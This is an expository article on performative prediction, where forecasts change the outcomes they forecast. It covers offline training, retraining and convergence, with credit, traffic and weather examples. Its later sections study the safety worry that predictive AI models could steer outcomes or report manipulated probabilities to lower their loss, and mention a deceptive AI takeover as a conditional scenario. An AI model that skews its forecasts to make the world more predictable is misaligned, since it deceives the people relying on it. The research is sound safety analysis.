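# Offline and online training of predictive models when predictions influence outcomes

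## Background: fixed data, live data and predictions that change outcomes

Predictive models use known information to estimate something not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers can train a model offline, on outcomes that all occurred before its first prediction, or online, on data that keep arriving while the model is in use. For many subjects, the choice depends mostly on cost and how recent the data need to be. When people act on the predictions, the choice also affects whether the model trains on outcomes it has influenced. For example, a bank that charges risky-looking borrowers more, or a navigation service that sends drivers down a side road, alters the outcomes that will later serve as training data. Training on such data may reward a model for influencing outcomes as well as for predicting them accurately, to an extent that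 depends on the training procedure.

### Models, losses and the fixed distribution

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. It uses facts about a case (the features, X) to predict the outcome, Y. The loss measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. Under the squared loss, a common choice, a model that gives a borrower a 70% chance of default has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the borrower defaults and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if the borrower repays. Training means searching for the θ with the lowest average loss over past cases, called the training set. A flexible enough formula can memorise those cases, so developers keep back other cases, called the evaluation set, and use the average loss on them to estimate how well the model will do in use.

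An average over old cases is informative about new ones only if both come from the same source. Textbook theory formalizes this by treating every case in training, evaluation and use as an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. A low average loss over enough held-out cases then implies, with high probability, a low expected loss on the next case. The theory assumes what *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes as an "immutable data-generating process impervious to any model's predictions".

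The assumption can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates external shifts in data, such as an ageing population, from internal ones, which result from decisions based on the model. For a weather model, climate change is an external shift, because forecasts do not cause it. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Aurora, a weather model with about 1.3 billion parameters, on records from 1959 to 1968 and then ran it through the years 1969 to 2022 in order. The model with frozen parameters tended to make larger errors where the distribution of near-surface temperature had moved further from its historical reference.

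### Two questions inside the word "online"

Xiong and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, continued training. Their system leaves the main model frozen and updates a small set of corrections, each time using only weather that has already happened. They therefore score each forecast before training on its outcome, so the 54-year stream provides both evaluation and training data. On six-hour forecasts, the corrections cut the mean squared error by about 9% for air temperature at the 850-hectopascal level (roughly 1.5 kilometres up) and by 59% for the 500-hectopascal geopotential, which describes pressure patterns at about five kilometres. Most AI weather systems still run with fixed parameters.

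Météo-France, the French weather service, has used a simpler form of online training for several years. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An algorithm computes a weighted average of the temperature forecasts from several existing models. Once the temperature has been measured, the algorithm gives more weight to the models that came close. The version in daily operation uses a sliding window of the past 60 days. The paper defines an online model as one that is "updated at each prediction", whether or not the predictions affect anything.

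The word "online" conflates two questions, whether data arrive while the model is in use and whether the model influences those data. A model that predicts temperature can receive new data during use, but it does not influence them. On a video platform, data arrive during use and the model does influence them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of a platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and displays the promising videos prominently. The prominence affects how long people watch, and those watch times are used in the next round of training. Either answer to the first question can occur with either answer to the second, so there are four cases.

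| | Predictions do not influence the outcomes | Predictions influence the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline:** training ends before use | A weather model fitted once to the records of 1959–1968 | A credit model fitted once to loans that its predecessor priced |
| **Online:** training continues during use | A temperature forecast reweighted as new measurements come in | A watch-time model retrained on viewing that its own rankings produced |

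The credit model is the easiest of these examples to misclassify. Its developers train it once on a finished dataset, and its predictions cannot change the loans already recorded there. But the predictions of the bank's previous model shaped that dataset. The records may contain only applicants whom the previous model approved, a distortion that Fybish and Susnjak describe, and they show how those applicants coped with interest rates based on its scores. Once the bank sets rates using the new model, borrowers face different terms and may default at different rates. An evaluation set from the same records cannot reveal this change because the previous model shaped it too.

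Online learning theory does not assume a fixed distribution. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) explains that strong guarantees are possible even when an adversary picks the data. The guarantees concern regret, which is how much worse a learner did than the best single alternative, judged only on the data that occurred. Pfitzner and colleagues give the bound for a simple weighting scheme that combines N forecasting models over T rounds. If the loss is convex and never exceeds M, and the learning rate is suitably chosen, the total regret against the best of the N models is at most M√((T/2) ln N). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the temperatures turn out to be.

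Judging alternatives on the data that occurred is misleading if the learner's own choices shaped that data, because the best alternative would have led to different data. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) makes this objection and proposes another measure, policy regret, which judges each alternative on the data that would have followed from using it. The paper also proves a limit on bandit algorithms, which see only the loss of the option they chose. If the environment can respond to the learner's entire past, no such algorithm can guarantee that its average policy regret shrinks to zero. Guarantees are possible when the environment's memory is bounded. Temperature forecasters, unlike banks, can ignore this problem because the atmosphere does not react to forecasts.

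### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that carries out an act instead of describing one, such as "I apologize".

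A prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. The standard example of a self-fulfilling effect comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field. A bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to have a self-defeating effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a crowd leaving a concert while a navigation system recommends the same small road to everyone, until that road is no longer the fastest. This happens because people follow the system's advice, without anyone trying to trick it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) attributes the difference between the two effects to how people respond to one another. Depositors in a bank run do what they expect others to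 do, while drivers avoiding a jam do the opposite.

A prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts and still be inaccurate. If the bank estimates a 20% risk of default and the resulting interest rate raises the risk to 26%, the estimate is too low. In the strict sense, a self-fulfilling prediction is a probability that is correct after the forecaster has announced it and people have acted on it. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. For the bank it might be 28%, if an estimate of 28% leads to loan terms under which 28% of such borrowers default. Social scientists debated whether such a probability exists long before machine learning researchers did.

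In his habilitation thesis of 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because any forecast published with authority would set off activity that changed the result. He held that forecasts of natural events were different. The sociologist Merton drew the same distinction in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), noting that predictions do not affect the orbit of Halley's comet. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that provokes behaviour which makes it true. He illustrated this with a parable about the Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money, but he applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.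 Other scholars have since rediscovered or renamed the idea several times. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the later names.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about market prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, gave Morgenstern a formal answer. They asked whether a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the result that follows, both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, at least one correct forecast exists, because R(P) − P cannot be negative at P = 0 or positive at P = 1, so it must equal zero at some P from 0 to 1. The argument also covers self-defeating effects. Suppose the share of drivers who take a side road is R(P) = 0.8 − 0.6P, so that a forecast of heavier traffic keeps more of them away. If the forecast is 80%,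 only 32% of drivers take the road, but a forecast of 50% comes true.

This proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that the forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster needs to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer setting, a general model of exchange under uncertainty, and found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

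### The distribution map and the deployed loss

Little of this work reached machine learning until Perdomo and colleagues circulated the first version of their paper in 2020. They keep the textbook set-up but replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data produced when the model with parameters θ is in use. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a single forecast that affects a whole market, whereas a credit model makes a separate prediction for each applicant and can influence each one individually. It can affect applicants' features as well as their outcomes, since they may change their payment patterns to get a better score. The distribution map covers both effects.

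A model's deployed loss is its average loss on the data that its own use produces. In symbols,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a case (features together with outcome), ℓ is the loss and E stands for the average. The literature calls this quantity performative risk, hence PR. If predictions have no influence, D(θ) is the same for every θ and the deployed loss is just the ordinary expected loss.

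The formula contains θ twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that there are two ways to be good at prediction. Let φ be the parameters of the model currently in use, so that the available data come from D(φ). The deployed loss of a new model θ equals its loss on those data plus the change in its loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). A developer can find a θ that fits the available data well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or a θ whose use pushes the data towards a distribution that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

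The distribution map is a simplification. It assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which model came before it or how long it has been running. It also leaves out external drift of the kind that affects weather models. In practice, the developer usually does not know the map and sees only samples from D(θ) for the models that have been in use.

### A coin whose bias depends on the prediction

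Perdomo and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a biased coin, an example small enough to work out by hand. The feature X is either +1 or −1, and the outcome Y is either 1 or 0. The model predicts that Y = 1 with probability 1/2 + θX, so its one parameter, θ, sets how far the prediction departs from even odds. The true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the strength of the feature's own connection with the outcome, which would exist without any predictions. The strength of the prediction's influence is ε, the fraction of the model's departure from even odds that carries over into the outcome. With ε = 0, this is an ordinary learning problem with a fixed distribution. A positive ε gives a self-fulfilling effect, and a negative ε gives a self-defeating one. Hardt builds the watch-time example in much the same way, with part of the watch time due to the video's quality and part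 due to the prediction.

In a lending example with μ = ε = 0.2, X = +1 marks borrowers with a poor record and Y = 1 means default. A model with θ = 0 predicts a 50% risk for every borrower, but 70% of those with a poor record default. With θ = 0.1, the prediction for this group rises to 60% and its default rate to 72%. With θ = 0.4, they rise to 90% and 78%. For borrowers with X = −1, the three predictions are 50%, 40% and 10%, and the default rates are 30%, 28% and 22%.

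Steering also occurs in this example. Suppose the model with θ = 0 is in use and the bank considers replacing it with θ = 0.3, which predicts an 80% chance of default for borrowers with a poor record. On the data now available, where 70% of them default, the new model's average squared loss is 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22. Once the new model is in use, their default rate rises to 76%, and the deployed loss is 0.76 × 0.2² + 0.24 × 0.8² = 0.184. By symmetry, both figures also hold for X = −1. The model's predictions are the same in both calculations, so the loss falls by 0.036 only because more borrowers with a poor record default and more of the others repay.

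## Training on a fixed dataset

Offline training cannot find the gain the bank got from steering in the last example, because it searches for good parameters using loans that ended before training began. A loan that defaulted remains a default whatever the new model predicts.

### Why recorded outcomes cannot reward influence

The bank first records the features and outcome of each past loan. The model then uses its current parameters to make a prediction for each loan. A program compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes and averages the losses, and an algorithm, usually gradient descent, changes the parameters to lower that average. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the average loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Prediction, scoring and adjustment repeat, often many thousands of times, while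 the recorded outcomes stay the same.

In the lending version of the coin example, μ = ε = 0.2. Suppose the bank gathered its data while it was forecasting a 50% risk for everyone. In that dataset, 70% of the borrowers with a poor record defaulted, and 30% of the others. If the dataset is large, the average squared loss of a model with parameter θ is

L(θ) = 0.21 + (θ − 0.2)².

The 0.21 would remain even for a forecaster who knew both default rates exactly, because knowing the rates is not enough to tell which individuals will default. The other term measures how far the predictions are from the rates. At θ = 0 the slope of this curve is −0.4. If each step moves θ downhill by a quarter of the slope, θ goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.15 and 0.175, and approaches 0.2. The trained model predicts 70% for one group and 30% for the other, exactly the rates in the dataset.

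The strength of the prediction's influence, ε, does not appear in L(θ). The bank was using θ = 0 when it gathered the data, so the term εθX was zero for every borrower. The loans would have been the same for any ε, including zero or a negative value. Training on this dataset therefore does not reward the model for influencing outcomes, and the data contain no evidence that it will influence them.

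The argument does not depend on the coin. For a model f and n recorded cases, the training loss is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where the outcomes yᵢ are constants. The model enters the sum only through its predictions for the recorded cases, so two models that agree on those cases have the same loss. Imagine that models A and B agree on every past loan but differ on applicants from a town where the bank has never lent. For these applicants A predicts a 60% risk. B predicts 95%, which leads the bank to charge so much that nearly all of them default. Once in use, B may well have the lower loss. On the dataset the two are exactly equal, and nothing in the training loss favours B. Nothing in it favours A either, which matters later in this section.

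*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to more ambitious strategies, such as a model trying to manipulate which data its developers collect next. The current training run would not reward the attempt, because the run uses only data already collected.

The model influences borrowers even though it has no incentive to. When the bank starts using θ = 0.2, the forecast default rate for borrowers with a poor record rises from 50% to 70%, their loan terms worsen, and 74% of them default. The forecast for the other borrowers is 30%, and 26% of them default. The model fit the old loans perfectly, but its forecasts for both groups are now off by four percentage points because the bank uses them. If the effect were self-defeating and of the same size (ε = −0.2), 66% of the first group would default, and the 70% forecast would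 be too high.

The bank might not notice the error by watching the average loss. The model's loss was 0.21 on the old data and is 0.04² + 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.194 in use, which looks like an improvement. The predictions have become less accurate as probabilities, but the loss falls because the outcomes have become more lopsided and so easier to predict. To notice the error, the bank would have to compare predicted and actual default rates within each group. In the self-defeating case, the loss would rise to 0.226, which would warn the bank.

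### What earlier decisions leave in the data

A fixed dataset is still influenced by earlier decisions. If the bank's previous model had used θ = 0.4, then 78% of borrowers with a poor record would have defaulted, and offline training would have produced θ = 0.28. Once in use, the new model would forecast a default rate of 78% for these borrowers, but only 75.6% of them would default. The forecast is now too high, even though only the previous model has changed.

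*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known real case. In the 1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was sound for predicting outcomes under the hospitals' existing practice, but using it to send patients with asthma home could have killed them by removing the treatment that lowered their risk. More data from the same hospitals would not have helped, because the data confounded the effect of asthma with the effect of the care that asthma prompted.

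A related error arises when a program carries out the decisions that a model predicts. Many AI agents began as models of this kind. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of an expert trader who can tell from private information whether a stock is about to rise. The expert buys before rises, sells before falls and always makes a profit. A model trained on the trades and profits, but not the private information, learns correctly that a profit follows every trade. If a program trades by sampling from the model's predictions, it buys and sells at random, but the model still predicts a profit each time because it treats these trades as evidence of private information, as the expert's trades were. Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, a term they take from earlier work, and suggest that it also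 affects language models. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper may guess "Maxwell" and then build on that name in later sentences as though somebody who knew the author had written it.

They demonstrated the effect with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of its code were the same in every game and five changed. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, could learn the ten constant digits but could only guess the others. It nevertheless predicted that its guesses would open the lock. The researchers then let it play, relabelled its unsuccessful games as failures and trained it further on the results. The gap between its predictions of success and the true frequencies, measured as a divergence between probability distributions, fell from 1.39 to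 0.18. Its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining corrected its predictions about its own actions but didn't give it the information that the experts had.

A second problem in the same paper arises even without hidden information. In a three-round card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who open with a diamond win, so two thirds of all winners opened with a heart. A program that chooses each move with the probability the model predicts for a winner will therefore open with a heart two times out of three. Opening with a heart is a mistake, because after an opening diamond the same program would always complete the winning sequence. The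 model's predictions reflect mistakes that random players make later in the game but the program would not.

Retraining on the program's own winning games gradually repairs this. The share of games that open with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on an optimal strategy in any finite game of this type, as long as the initial players sometimes try every move. They also tested it on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), with a model of 2.7 million parameters trained on all 255,168 possible games. Playing first against a random opponent, and counting a draw as half a win, the model scored 0.71 on average when prompted for winning play. Two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83. The measured mismatch between the model's general predictions and its winning play fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63.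 This does not contradict the theory, which implies a decline only in the limit, but it means the improvement in play cannot simply be attributed to a shrinking mismatch.

These are small models in toy games, and the paper leaves full-scale language models to later work. The remedy works by adding data on what happened after the model acted, and those data depend on the model. A developer who adopts it therefore gives up the fixed outcomes that prevented influence from improving the model's performance in training.

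### How a model trained offline answers when the answer matters

The one-parameter credit model predicts 70% for a borrower with a poor record whether or not anybody acts on the prediction, because its formula doesn't take that into account. A large language model, however, has been trained on a great deal of text about banks, markets and forecasters, and the wording of a question may make it obvious that people will act on the answer. Researchers disagree about what such a model will do if all its training was offline.

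In the coin example, suppose a much more capable model was trained offline on the bank's old loans and also has a good estimate, from other sources, of how borrowers respond to the bank's rates. At least three rules would fit the old loans equally well. The figures are for borrowers with a poor record.

| Rule the model might follow | Forecast on the old loans | Forecast in use | Default rate in use | Loss in use |
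|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the default rate that would hold if the forecast had no effect | 70% | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Give the default rate that will hold once the bank has acted on the forecast | 70% | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Give whichever figure leads to the lowest loss | 70% | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

No forecast could affect the old loans, so the rules all give the same result on that data. This includes the rule that selects for low loss, because squared loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probability has the lowest expected loss when the forecast cannot affect the outcome. When the forecast can affect the outcome, the same rule overstates the risk by almost seven points, because doing so lowers the expected loss.

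An early version of the argument that steering never develops appears in the comments on *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a 2019 forum post about models that learn by filling in missing parts of a file. The post describes a hypothetical model that completes a sentence about a new EU law with a plea for somebody to feed it zeros. The plea is a bad guess at the next words, but if somebody complied, every later prediction would be easy. A commenter, interstice, replied that gradient descent would not produce this behaviour. If the model predicts a law about potatoes and the text has corn, the update makes "corn" more likely. Nothing in the update credits a prediction for making later ones easier, so training discourages the plea as a bad guess. The poster wondered whether a model might learn the trick through abstract concepts instead of particular words. Interstice answered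 that gradient descent would also weaken any abstraction that led to bad local predictions.

That reply is convincing for any behaviour that reduces accuracy during training. But the loss-minimizing rule in the table does not increase the loss on the old loans, so gradient descent has no error there to correct.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. They accept that a question-answering system built to maximize its long-run accuracy could gain by making the world more predictable. Their main safeguard is to compute the training objective on a static dataset. Only the model's parameters can then change during training, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can raise its reward by changing its surroundings.

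They also argue from simplicity. Their system would give longer theories a lower prior probability, so ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory's prior probability 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times lower. Planning would also use computation that the model needs for accurate predictions. Both penalties seem to apply to a goal that does nothing to explain the data. The penalties are weaker for reasoning about how forecasts change behaviour, since a good model of stock markets or elections needs some of that reasoning anyway.

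The 2019 post describes two ways a model might come to represent its own influence. It could learn from experience, but training on downloaded documents in a predetermined order doesn't provide that experience. A capable model could also use abstract reasoning to connect what it has learned about how people use AI systems with the fact that it is one. According to the post, this second route was much harder to block. Removing all information about AI from the training data looked impossible. Keeping the model free of any information about itself was appealing, but the post gave no precise definition of what that would mean. Nobody had a method that would let an overseer detect and delete the connection.

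*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines whether language models could serve as safe predictors. It points out that training text already contains material from which a model could learn how predictions affect outcomes. People write about what will happen, taking into account that others are making forecasts too, and some of the text reflects the forecasts of earlier models. In one example, users ask a model trained on historical share prices and news for a price one year ahead, intending to trade on the answer. If the model predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. Predicting a rise might have been just as self-fulfilling, and choosing between such predictions raises further problems.

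Hubinger and colleagues are concerned about which outcomes a model would favor if it maximized accuracy. Forecasts are most accurate for situations that hardly vary, and they observe that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They do not assume that models will generally maximize accuracy, but they consider it plausible, and dangerous if it happens.

Hubinger and colleagues take a position between the other two, arguing that historical data train a model neither to allow for its predictions' effects on outcomes nor to ignore them. The data contain no case in which the model's prediction changed the outcome, so training gives it no incentive to allow for such effects. But they also contain no case in which a prediction should have changed the outcome and failed to, so training gives it no incentive to ignore them. Whether the model allows for these effects therefore depends on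 how it generalizes to a situation absent from its training data.

Rubi and Johannes, two of the paper's co-authors, had argued this at more length in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its predictions when choosing them, and "consequence-aware" if it doesn't. They think complete blindness would be ideal for safety, but that it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train for it. They are more hopeful about a weaker property, honestly reporting the probabilities the model estimates. A model that maximizes its score has to estimate the same probabilities as an honest model and then also work out which report would score best. During offline training this extra step never improves the score, so if training favours simpler computations, it should favour honest reports.

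In the table, this argument counts against the rule that answers 83%. It gives no reason to prefer either 70% or 75%, since both are honest answers to slightly different questions. The argument concerns only what training probably favours, so it does not rule out the 83% rule. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, a forum post from 2021, warns against assuming that a learning algorithm will never do something merely because it has no incentive to. The analyst may have overlooked a way the behaviour is useful, or the behaviour may be simple enough to arise by chance.

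### What the evidence supports

The padlock experiment comes closest here to a direct observation. When a model trained only offline began to act, it kept predicting as if an expert were acting. It did not account for its own role, correctly or incorrectly. This fits the view that such models do not develop steering. But this model had seen only padlock games, so it could hardly have represented the alternative, and the result provides little evidence about a model trained on most of the internet.

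Hubinger and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about language models. They describe a language model as predicting the output of a "camera", meaning the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A model may have learned a camera that stopped recording when its developers collected the data. If so, when asked for an article from 2050, it would produce what somebody today might write under that date. Its answer would not depend on what 2050 will really be like, or on how the answer itself could affect 2050.

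The researchers' best guess was that models of the time mostly behaved this way. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, tended to use "today" to mean the present even when its instructions specified a future date. A related model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept one dated 2100, and it accepted reports of midterm election victories in years without midterms. The researchers called the evidence anecdotal and preliminary, and the models are now several generations old. They also expected that developers could train models to make real predictions about the future, for instance by presenting the training text in date order. Such training would remove whatever protection this habit gives.

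The evidence about more capable systems is theoretical rather than observational. Bengio and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that a goal-directed process forms inside a model even though the loss never rewarded one. They propose consequence-invariant training, which bars any training signal that comes from the effects of a deployed prediction, but they do not claim that this alone rules out such a process. They argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that models with such a pattern of errors are rare among the models that reach a given loss. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous model, provided that training does not happen to concentrate on the rare ones. They give reasons to expect this condition to hold but have not measured it in a trained system.

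The formula for the loss shows that fixed data give no reward for influence. The prediction that a model trained on such data will never exert influence strategically is much less well established, because it depends on which of many equally good rules the model learns, and there is little evidence about that. The simplicity argument suggests that honest reporting is more likely than score-seeking, but it doesn't give a probability.

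### Changing the question instead of the training

Users who cannot be sure how a model will treat its own influence can try asking it about situations in which it has none. Hubinger and colleagues examine several versions of this approach, the simplest of which is to ask what would happen if nobody read the prediction. However, people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. In a better version, people commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produces a certain value, and then ask about the case in which it does. The random number then explains why nobody read the prediction. But other predictive systems may still forecast what this one would have answered, and people may act on those forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues were generally pessimistic about this approach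 and preferred to ask about worlds that contain no powerful AI at all.

Another option is to ask only about the past, since a prediction cannot cause an event that is already over. The model still has to predict the answer if the question is about the months between its last training data and its construction. This restriction limits what users can learn, and it works only if the model treats those months as past. Otherwise, the model may treat its answer as an influence on what happens in them.

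In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest asking for the probability of an event assuming that someone deletes the answer immediately. They note that this probability is undefined if the imagined situation contradicts what the model has learned. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, and here both numbers are zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, so the objective doesn't settle the answer, just as the old loans didn't settle the choice between the rules in the table. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system assess whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

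All these methods keep the dataset fixed, but only for one training run. Even the strict procedure in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues allows a later run to use a larger dataset that includes outcomes observed after deployment. In the lending example, the next dataset would include the 74% default rate that the first model helped produce.

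## Retraining on data the model has influenced

When the bank fits a second model to that dataset, the forecast default rate for borrowers with a poor record rises from 70% to 74%. The bank then offers them slightly worse terms, and 74.8% of them default. The forecast is still too low, but by 0.8 percentage points instead of four. Organisations handle many kinds of shifting data this way, by repeatedly collecting recent outcomes, fitting a new model and putting it into use.

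### The coin example, round by round

Retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ),

where "argmin" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest. The distribution depends on the old model, θₜ, and stays the same while the search for the new one goes on. Each round is therefore an ordinary offline training run, which gives no reward for influence. The influence acts between rounds, by changing the data for the next one.

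In the coin example, the model that best fits the latest data is the one whose forecasts equal the latest default rates, so the rule becomes θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ. If μ = ε = 0.2 and the bank starts by forecasting 50% for everyone, the figures for borrowers with a poor record are as follows.

| Round | θ | Forecast | Default rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
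| 2 | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Limit | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

Retraining stops changing θ when θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The distance to this value shrinks to a fifth in each round because ε = 0.2. The limit does not depend on the starting point. For example, starting from θ = 0.4, retraining gives 0.28, 0.256 and 0.2512. If the effect is self-defeating (ε = −0.2), θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168, overshooting by less each time, and settles at 1/6, a forecast of about 67%.

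A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A developer can test whether a model is performatively stable without knowing the distribution map, which describes how the data depend on the model in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the developer only needs to collect data while the model is in use, fit a new model to those data and see whether the new model does better on them.

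The stable forecast of 75% is also self-fulfilling in the strict sense, since 75% of these borrowers default. A stable forecast is not always this accurate, because stability requires only that no other model of the same form fits better. If the bank's formula had to give every borrower the same forecast, the stable forecast would be 50%, although 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default.

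### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss and the distribution map meet three conditions. First, the loss must be strongly convex with constant γ, which means that it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2 and so has one minimum. Second, the loss must be smooth with constant β, which means that a small change to a case or to the parameters alters its slope by at most β times the size of the change. Third, the model's influence must be limited, so that changing the parameters by a given distance moves the distribution of the data by at most ε times that distance, where the sensitivity ε is below γ/β. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

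Under these conditions, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, β and γ both equal 2 and the sensitivity ε is 0.2, so the factor is 0.2, as in the table.

The proof compares the results of retraining from two different models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the new models, and let r be the distance between them. On the data that φ produces, the average loss has zero slope at G(φ), because that is its minimum. On the data that θ produces, the minimum lies at G(θ), a distance r away, so strong convexity makes the slope at G(φ) at least γr. Exchanging one dataset for the other therefore changes the slope at G(φ) by at least γr. But the two distributions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, so smoothness allows a change of at most βε‖θ − φ‖. It follows that

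r ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

If retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most a fixed factor below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting model.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions fails. Their example of an abrupt response could describe a school that helps every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%. Suppose the help always works and nobody graduates without it. If the model forecasts 0% for everyone, all the students get help and graduate. The retrained model then forecasts 100%, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. With further retraining, the forecasts keep alternating between 0% and 100%. No stable forecast exists, because the graduation rate jumps from 100% to 0% at the cutoff. Grunberg and Modigliani's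 argument that a correct public forecast exists depends on continuity, which rules out such jumps.

If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge even when the model has little influence on the outcome. In one example, the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. If θ starts slightly above zero, the best fit to the resulting data is −1, and the best fit to the data after that is 1. For any positive ε, retraining keeps alternating between −1 and 1 and never reaches the stable model at θ = 0.

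If forecasts influence outcomes too strongly, repeated retraining may never settle on a correct forecast, even when one exists. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) models travel-time forecasts in which predicting a slow journey keeps drivers off the route and makes the journey faster. Suppose the trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute of the forecast above 30 shortens the trip by half a minute. Retraining then produces successive rainy-day forecasts of 42, 36, 39 and 37.5 minutes, which eventually settle at the correct value of 38. If each extra minute in the forecast shortened the trip by a full minute, the forecasts would alternate between 42 and 30 forever, although a forecast of 36 would be correct.

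To test retraining on less artificial data, Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulation from 18,357 records in a public dataset, 45% of them defaults. A bank scores applicants by logistic regression on ten features. Applicants can alter three of these to look safer: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many property loans they hold. They weigh a lower predicted risk against the effort of changing, and so shift each of the three features by −ε times its weight in the model. With ε = 1 and a weight of 0.5, everyone lowers that feature by half a standard deviation. These changes do not affect whether they default.

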